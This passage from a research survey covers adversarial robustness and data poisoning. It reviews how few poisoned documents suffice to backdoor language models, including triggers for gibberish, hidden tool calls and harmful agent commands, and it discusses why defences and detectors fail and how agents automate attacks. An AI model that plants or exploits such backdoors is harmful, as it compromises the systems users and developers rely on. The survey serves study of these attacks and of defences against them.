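The attack had computed the loss on each word of the false caption as if the model had already written the words before it. When the model ran, it began with the correct first word, and then the next word of the false caption ranked 3,488th among 152,064 possibilities. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that much of the model's robustness comes from the part that writes the text. That may be true for this attack, but Jia and colleagues got commercial models to describe the wrong picture by targeting the image features instead. A failed caption attack is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a better attack.

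## How much training data must an opponent corrupt?

A network can learn even when most of its training labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. An opponent who chooses the corruption can plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the gap arises because the experiments with random errors measured ordinary accuracy, while the backdoor experiments measured a single hidden behaviour.

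### Random labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures plus copies of those pictures with random labels, then tested the networks on clean data.

| Pictures | Random labels per correct one | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
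| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

Some random labels are right by chance. In the MNIST test with 100 random labels for each correct one, every 101 labels for a digit include about 11 for the right class and 10 for each of the nine wrong classes. The effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel, leaving a weak signal for the right class, and the network needs more clean data to learn from it. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

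Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a matching theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If there are K classes and the errors are spread evenly among them, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, and about 89 per cent of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong.

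If the correct class leads each wrong class by only 11 labels to 10, an opponent could reverse that lead by moving one label in every 101 from the correct class to a chosen wrong class. A network that had learned the correct class despite 89 per cent random errors would then probably learn the wrong one because of 1 per cent deliberate errors. Rolnick and colleagues tested a related case by making some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. They write that they model bad labels as a random process rather than as the work of an adversary.

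### One optimisation inside another

Biggio and Roli's two-level formula for poisoning describes an opponent who wants general damage. That opponent picks the poison D_c so that w\*, the weights learned from the clean and poisoned data together, give the highest loss on the clean test inputs D_val. An opponent who wants a backdoor instead solves

minimise L(D_trig, w\*) + L(D_val, w\*) over D_c,

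where D_trig contains inputs with the trigger, each paired with the output the opponent wants. The backdoor problem rewards the opponent for keeping the model accurate on clean inputs, so that nobody notices.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out how far the trained weights move when a small share η of the data is poisoned. Let w₀ be the weights that clean training would give, H the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at w₀, and g the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned data there. If the losses are smooth and w₀ is a proper minimum, then

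w\* − w₀ ≈ −η H⁻¹ g.

The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this move raises it only in proportion to η². The loss on triggered inputs need not be at a minimum, so it can fall in proportion to η. Ignoring constants, with η at 0.001, the clean loss rises by about one part in a million, while the loss on triggered inputs can fall by about one part in a thousand. The constants can favour the opponent further, because clean data without the trigger hardly constrain how the model responds to it, so H is small in that direction and H⁻¹ is large.

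General damage to real language models departs from the η² rule. Halder and colleagues trained models on text with a controlled share η of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to η^a, where a was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do because they were measuring overall quality. In a simplified regression model with heavy-tailed data, they derived two different exponents, depending on whether the number of samples grows at the same rate as the number of dimensions or much faster. For one choice of tail, cutting the corrupted share tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

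### What a blind opponent can do

To solve the two-level problem exactly, an opponent must know the training data and the learning algorithm. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) examines how much harm an opponent can do without knowing either. This opponent knows only which family of distributions the true one belongs to, and adds fake samples until they make up a share η of the data.

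In the simplest attack, the fakes are spread evenly over all possible values. If that range has a volume of 1, then n samples are worth at most

n(1 − η)²/η

clean ones, even to a learner who knows exactly how the opponent made the fakes. At η = 0.8 they are worth no more than 5 per cent of n, whereas a learner who could spot and discard every fake would keep 20 per cent. At η = 0.5 the two figures are equal, and for smaller shares the formula adds nothing to the obvious loss.

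A better attack draws the fakes from another distribution in the same family as the real one, and the learner doesn't know which. If a share η of the n samples is fake, the data are worth at most n(1 − 2η)²/η clean samples. That is a tenth of n when η is 0.4, and zero when η is one half, the usual limit in robust statistics. Below 25 per cent, this bound is also uninformative, because it exceeds n. Beatson and colleagues prove limits that apply to every possible learner, but an opponent who knows this little must corrupt a very large share of the data before those limits restrict the learner.

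### About 250 documents

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) reported a backdoor that needed far less corrupted data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained every combination three times.

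Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate visibly damaged text.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. "Near-constant" describes the number of documents needed for success better than the strength of the effect. In Anthropic's published charts, the final increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the others.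 With 500 documents, the increases were much closer together across the four sizes.

Souly and colleagues checked the pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

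The pretraining result has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survived realistic safety training, and in the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small compared with commercial ones.

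### Why the share hardly matters

Suppose that every poisoned document contains the trigger, and that a share t of the clean documents contains it too. Among all the training documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is

η/(η + (1 − η)t).

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, t is zero and the result is 1, however small η is. Everything the model learns about the trigger then comes from the opponent. Adding a billion clean documents without the trigger doesn't change this, and the attack then depends only on how many examples the model needs to learn the rule. If 2,500 clean documents also contained the trigger, 250 poisoned ones would make up only 9 per cent of the documents containing it, and the share would probably start to matter.

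An opponent who wants general damage cannot confine the poison to inputs containing a secret trigger, so the poison has to compete with clean data about the same ordinary inputs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives an example without a trigger, in which planted public comments favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for that entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01 per cent and 18.6 points at 0.1 per cent.

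Statistical models that assume a fixed contamination fraction, η, fit the backdoor badly. They overstate what the opponent can supply, because a fixed η gives the opponent more documents whenever the builders collect more data. Earlier work on pretraining often assumed 0.1 per cent, which for the 13-billion-parameter language model would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Someone who can publish 250 web pages doesn't become able to publish 155,000 because the language model is larger.

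Fraction-based guarantees can also miss the damage from a backdoor, because they limit average error on clean data. Suppose a training method provably limits the extra error on clean inputs to η, even under strong contamination, where the adversary replaces samples after seeing them. The trained model could meet this limit, which would be excellent by the standards of robust statistics, and still contain a perfect backdoor, because triggered inputs almost never occur in clean data and so add almost nothing to the average error.

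The opponent also doesn't need to see the sample. Souly and colleagues made their poisoned data from a fixed recipe, without solving the two-level problem or inspecting the model's weights. Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem had suggested that seeing the sample adds little to an opponent's power. In Souly and colleagues' attack, a good choice of target made up for nearly everything the opponent didn't know.

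### What the 2026 studies add

Later experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they do not support the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 per cent success rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean data kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, so an opponent who used more poisoned than clean examples risked producing a model that made the calls without it.

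Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered other users in German. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

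Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the German influence to the task. Clean lists show the task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the predicted strength of the backdoor is

1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c describe how strongly training resists the two explanations. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. Unlimited clean data can't push the strength above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the poisoned count sets the ceiling. With 500 poisoned examples, it is 0.25.

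The formula can't explain why very large numbers of poisoned lists sometimes worked without clean data, or why the effect weakened again when clean data was so plentiful that a typical training batch contained no poison. But the experiments contradict the usual assumption that lowering η can only help the defender.

An opponent appears to need more poisoned data to plant more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data planted a backdoor that made the agent run a harmful command, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, one kind of trigger produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts, but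 another kind did so for only 10.5 per cent. With the weaker trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the figure was 1.4 per cent in a single training run.

The backdoor grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Since all of Hu and colleagues' models trained on the same amount of text, this comparison can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the training data. In the propaganda study, however, larger models kept proportionally less of the planted preference after instruction tuning. A secret trigger and an open preference may well behave differently, because ordinary tuning data are more likely to contradict the preference.

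In some theory, the poisoned share still matters. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model with one artificial neuron to find how strong the trigger must be for a given poisoned share. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, but only about three times as strong if it can. Their experiments on small image sets are consistent with this. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it can't give a number of poisoned examples, but it suggests why networks that learn their own features are easy to attack.

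### Medians and covariance filters

DeepMoM guards against bad samples by taking a median over blocks of data. A more direct use of robust statistics would take the median of each coordinate separately, for instance of the changes to each weight computed from individual training samples. This defence works only if the clean values are roughly symmetric and the opponent controls less than half of the samples. It fails in high dimension because small shifts in the medians add up, as they did for pixel values. With 5 per cent contamination and a million weights, the combined shift can reach 66σ, and the opponent can choose a harmful direction for it, much as a gradient sign attack does with pixels. A median also discards information that only a few samples support, including many of the rare facts that a language model ought to learn.

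Covariance filtering looks at all the coordinates together. The defender finds the direction in which the data vary most, checks whether the variance is larger than clean data could produce, removes the samples farthest out in that direction, and repeats. The method can handle strong contamination, but the defender has to know roughly how much clean data vary and what share may be corrupt. If the poisoned samples have a mean at a distance Δ from the clean mean, they add

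η(1 − η)Δ²

to the variance in that direction. A distant group that makes up 5 per cent of the samples is easy to see this way, but with a share of 0.00016 per cent, the poison would have to lie about 790σ away to add even one σ².

This blind spot is harmless when the filter is used for its original purpose, estimating a mean. A group that adds less than σ² to the variance can move the mean by at most about √η · σ, which is 0.0013σ at that share. But a backdoor doesn't need to move the mean.

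Spectral signatures, a defence that Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, apply the same idea to a network's internal features, where training may have made the trigger stand out. The defender trains on the suspect data, collects the features of all samples with one label, and finds the direction in which they vary most. The defender then removes the samples furthest from the average along that direction and trains again. The threat model is a backdoor whose samples form a noticeable minority within one class, and the defender knows an upper limit on their number. The defence can fail if the minority is too small or if its features don't separate from the clean ones. Opponents who also control the training have exploited the second weakness by training the network to give poisoned and clean samples similar features.

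A related filter relies on networks learning poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean samples have an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly. It instead gathers low-loss samples into a subset rich in poison, trains a strongly backdoored model on that subset, and uses this model to identify the remaining poisoned samples. But Clarke and colleagues' model learned nothing from their number lists when all the data were poisoned, so concentrating such poison might hide the backdoor instead of strengthening it.

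*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that a defender can learn to recognise even a trigger defined by a hidden rule, by rerunning the attacker's procedure on as many samples as the attacker used, each labelled by whether it contains the trigger. These labels are hard to get, and a defender who already had them for the training data could delete the samples containing the trigger.

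### Voting across separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation (2020) doesn't try to find the poison. The defender splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part by its content alone, so adding one sample never moves the others. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, an opponent who adds m samples can change at most m votes, and each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same if

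n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

This guarantee is stated as a number of corrupted samples rather than a fraction of the training data, which suits the backdoor results. It holds no matter how the opponent writes those samples, and it covers inputs that contain the trigger. It doesn't cover adversarial examples, which can fool even models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from little data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test pictures against only nine added training pictures. To certify anything against 250 documents, the defender would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them gives each about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Five hundred such models would be a poor substitute for one with 13 billion parameters, and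 it isn't obvious how they should vote on a paragraph of text.

The certificate assumes that one poisoned document is enough to capture a model, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. If the data were split into only five parts, each would contain an average of 50 of the 250 poisoned documents. If the threshold stayed the same, the opponent would need around 1,250 documents to capture all five models, or 750 if they could put them all in three chosen parts. This estimate is a guess based on one narrow kind of backdoor, and each model would train on only a fifth of the data.

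## How can a defence be tested against an opponent who adapts to it?

Engineers can test road-sign classifiers against ordinary corruption with the same pictures for years, because fog and blur don't change in response to the classifier. ImageNet-C, for example, contains the same corrupted pictures for every network. An opponent, however, can study a new network and compute new changes for it. A fixed set of attacked pictures therefore mostly measures how well a network resists attacks computed for an earlier network.

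Random noise is also easier to test against than an adversary, because the tester can sample it. If a network classifies 80 per cent of noisy pictures correctly, a test on 10,000 of them gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Four times as many pictures would halve that error. When an adversarial attack fails on a picture, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and the tester usually can't tell which. Each miss makes the defence look better than it is, so testing on more pictures doesn't correct the error from a weak attack.

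### What can one claim from a score?

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures with a fixed perturbation budget. It scores 60 per cent under a weak attack and 35 per cent under a stronger one, and a mathematical proof guarantees its robustness within that budget on 20 per cent of the pictures.

| Result | What it establishes | What one may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60% under the weak attack | The classifier fails on at least 400 pictures | Robust accuracy is at most 60% |
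| 35% under the stronger attack | It fails on at least 650 pictures | Robust accuracy is at most 35% |
| Proof for 20% | No change within the budget works on 200 pictures | Robust accuracy is at least 20% |

The true figure for these pictures lies between 20 and 35 per cent, and nobody knows what a better attack would do to the remaining 150. The weak attack still lowers the upper bound if it succeeded on pictures where the stronger one failed; 20 such pictures would reduce it to 33 per cent. A rival classifier that scores 30 per cent under the same attack isn't necessarily less robust, since its upper bound may be closer to its true figure. Extending the results to all pictures of the same kind adds a sampling error of about 3 points either way.

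Tests can rarely establish a defence's exact robust accuracy. *RobustBench* notes that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that proofs often give lower bounds far below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained to make such proofs easier.

### Defences that hid the gradient

An upper bound can be very loose when the attack follows the gradient and the defence makes the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the rounded version, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The network still makes errors, but the attack can't find them. Because the rounded picture is close to the original, an opponent can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the network's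 answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this approach in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* against defences with steps that have no useful slope. They averaged the slopes over many random draws to attack defences that change the picture at random. When a defence first ran a long repeated calculation that made the slopes vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could avoid that calculation.

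"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to be robust against an opponent with full knowledge, but none had a proof. Seven of the defences hid their gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. The other two defences were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, whose published claims held up, and a closely related method.

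Athalye and colleagues also list ways to spot a failed test. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses the model's weights should beat one that doesn't. An attack that can change the image by any amount should always succeed, because it could replace the stop sign with a picture of something else. If a test fails any of these checks, the attack is probably at fault, but passing them proves little. Carlini and colleagues include a long checklist of common flaws in their 2019 guidelines, but describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. They also mention that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR study took five times longer than testing them.

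Hidden gradients are still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings. It also cites a study of defences that clean each picture with a generative model, which found that these defences were less robust than published results had suggested, partly because of faulty gradients.

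### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. (The sample-adaptive adversary of robust statistics differs in that it adapts to the data.) *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

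Defences have failed even after adaptive testing. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had gone through adaptive tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the published figure. Most added no robustness. The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate among all defences. But they reported on every defence they had chosen, so they didn't leave out any that survived.

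The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even an attack that reached the highest possible loss could fail to fool the network. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Training against a weak attack can also make the defence itself less robust. Many papers combined their idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the networks had trained against an attack that couldn't reliably find their errors.

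### Standard suites

Few researchers have the time to design a new attack for every defence, so a standard suite of attacks is a useful first test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a suite designed to need no tuning. Its versions of projected gradient descent start with large steps. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and restart from the best point found so far.

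One of the two versions also replaces the cross-entropy loss, which can fail when a network's scores are simply scaled up. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives "stop" a probability of 0.9. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but lowers the probability of the other class to about 10⁻⁹⁵. The slopes of the loss are proportional to that probability, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the slopes become zero too. The replacement loss divides one gap between scores by another, so the factor of 100 cancels.

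Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that uses slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the standard version gave a figure more than 10 per cent lower. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

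Using a common suite of attacks also avoids some basic mistakes. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found faults that kept many of them from finding better solutions or running at all.

A test suite works only for the kinds of defence its designers had in mind. *RobustBench* excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because no standard test is reliable for them. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the defences it ranks.

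A defence may pass a standard test only because of how the test defines success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence that gives each class a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to put attacked pictures of cats into the class "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat". AutoAttack, the standard test, only tries to push a picture out of "cat", and the easiest way out leads to "dummy cat", so the system still gives the right answer. When Yu and colleagues pushed the picture away from both classes, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 58.61 to 29.52 per cent. Against one version of the defence, their basic attack reduced robust accuracy to 35.60 per cent and a longer, combined attack reduced it to 26.42 per cent, so stronger attacks may lower these figures further.

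### Proofs from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer for a particular picture. Randomised smoothing, the best-known certification method for large networks, uses random noise to protect against perturbations chosen by an opponent. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class the network outputs most often.

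Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an opponent can move the picture without changing the outcome of this vote. If the network gives the leading class to a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B, the vote stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, 90 per cent of the votes for "stop" and 5 per cent for the runner-up, R is about 0.73.

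The proof looks for the worst network that would produce the same votes. With two classes, that network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the opponent's change δ. Adding δ lowers the share of votes for "stop" from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. They needed the boundary to be nearly flat, whereas here the flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for any network at all. The guarantee covers only the vote, and the underlying network may still be easy to fool.

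Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. A picture counts towards certified accuracy only if the vote is both correct and provably stable.

| L2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These budgets are small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of a step in an ordinary image file. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet allows every value to move by four steps, so the 49 per cent can't be compared with the 62 per cent that *MeanSparse* reaches under AutoAttack. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the votes alone can't certify any change longer than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other researchers' attempts to cover regions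 of other shapes by using different kinds of noise.

Certificates are also slow to produce, because nobody can compute the vote shares exactly and they have to be estimated from many noisy copies. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 copies "stop", the true share is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies a distance of 2.46σ in the two-class case. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the distance is 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation extends the certified distance by only about half.

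### Can a program recognise a deliberate change?

A classifier wouldn't have to classify an attacked picture correctly if it could detect the attack and withhold a label. Such a detector would have to identify something like the intent in Huang and Lederer's definition from the pixels alone.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows how it was trained and practises on a copy, and the third knows everything about it. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their makers believed, even against the first attacker. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

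One of the detectors, a network with an extra class for altered pictures, caught 98.5 per cent of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the detector had to reject 40 per cent of unaltered pictures to catch 70 per cent of altered ones, even when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic; the detectors had learned to recognise the traces of particular attacks.

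Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, helps to explain why detection is so hard by proving that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Suppose that a detector classifies a clean picture x correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either classifies it correctly or rejects it. An opponent then moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects the result, the new classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that answer. The search must succeed because x itself is in range, and the answer must be correct because any picture found lies within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to ε/2.

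For a deep network, this search would take an impossible amount of computing time. Because the theorem describes a classifier that nobody can run, it doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, but it can be used to check published claims. One paper claimed 75 per cent robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 detector with an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a slow classifier with the same accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

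Tramèr takes this as a reason to suspect the claims, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that more computing power in training helps. This weakens the argument somewhat, but Tramèr's classifier would use its extra power only at prediction time. The theorem also requires a true distance between pictures. The usual measure of a sticker's size isn't one, so the theorem doesn't cover detectors of stickers.

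### Testing malware detectors

Fixed test sets are useful for malware because it is hard to alter a malicious file and keep it running. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) provides such a set, but acknowledges that many of its samples evade only the less robust classifiers, so a detector that catches them all may only be stronger than the detectors used to make them.

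A detector can also do well in a test by accident. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which ranks detectors for Windows programs, points out that some read only part of each file. If an attack adds its content outside that part, the detector never processes it and looks robust. An opponent who knew this would put the changes in the part the detector reads.

Detectors are also hard to compare fairly, because testers usually attack only the files that a detector already catches. A detector that catches only the most blatant malware therefore faces an easier test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this problem by using only files that all the compared detectors catch, but this leaves out the borderline files, which are probably the easiest to disguise.

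*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that proofs covering only small changes are unrealistic for malware, and notes that randomised smoothing made one Windows detector much less accurate. It builds instead on monotonic detectors, in which adding certain features to a file can never make the file look less malicious. Padding malware with harmless features of that kind therefore doesn't help the attacker, however many are added.

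The most realistic of these studies is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which examined a neural network that Gmail's malware protection partly depends on. Changing a few bytes in a file could fool the network. The researchers then tested a defence against an opponent who puts heavy resources into training more models with the same pipeline, and they report a 75 per cent increase in robustness.

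### Letting AI agents write the attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. This is still a fair criticism of fixed attack suites such as AutoAttack. But an AI agent can read a defence's code, try an attack and revise it when it fails, which is much of what the researchers did by hand.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defences of image classifiers. It includes 24 defences with tidy code from a teaching course and 51 implementations from real research projects. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the course defences but only 37 per cent of the research ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 and 30 per cent, respectively.

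Messy code seems to have caused much of the difference. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best agent of the time got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and completed a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. The researchers had trouble too. They found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could get the code of only 46 to work after a few hours' effort on each.

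Those agents are more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones can probably do better than 37 per cent. The tests cost between about 50 cents and 4 dollars per defence in the earlier version, so the makers of a new defence could afford to run one before publishing.

Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly wrote and improved attacks on language models whose weights they could access, until the attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. The researchers argue that this kind of automated search should become the minimum standard for testing a defence.

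## Do real attackers resemble the assumed opponent?

Tests of image classifiers usually assume an opponent who receives a correctly classified picture, knows the network's weights and may change each colour value only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would have to attack in this way, and found none. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences and described them as "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Ian Goodfellow, whose earlier work had helped to start this research, co-wrote the paper.

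### What may the attacker start from?

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by who chooses the original input and what the altered one must still be like.

| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the original? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A version people can't tell from the original | Someone else | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | Someone else | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright detector |
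| Anything that wouldn't make a person suspicious | The attacker | An advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Anything with a certain content or function | The attacker | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream a fight illegally don't need to hide their changes to the video, because their viewers want to see the fight and will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of someone's television screen. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there may be no original to compare it with.

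The first row was empty, but Nightshade now partly fits it. An artist who uses Nightshade starts with a finished picture and wants the picture to keep looking the same. However, Nightshade poisons training data, while Gilmer and colleagues were writing about attacks on trained models.

Even where small changes would work, an attacker may have an easier option. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A more robust classifier wouldn't help. The car needs a way to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind can also blow them down.

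An attacker may not have to alter any inputs. They can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on clean data. An attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 pictures would need about 200 attempts on average against the best ordinary networks, which are 99.5 per cent accurate, but only about 16 against *MeanSparse*, which is 93.6 per cent accurate.

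In a separate passage of the same paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much this matters. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A gradient attack can produce an error from almost any picture, while the test set attack doesn't help someone who needs one particular sign misread.

The objection is a convincing criticism of papers that claim to make real systems safer. It doesn't show that attackers don't attack machine learning systems, and Gilmer and colleagues cite spam and malware as long-standing examples of such attacks.

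### What security companies see

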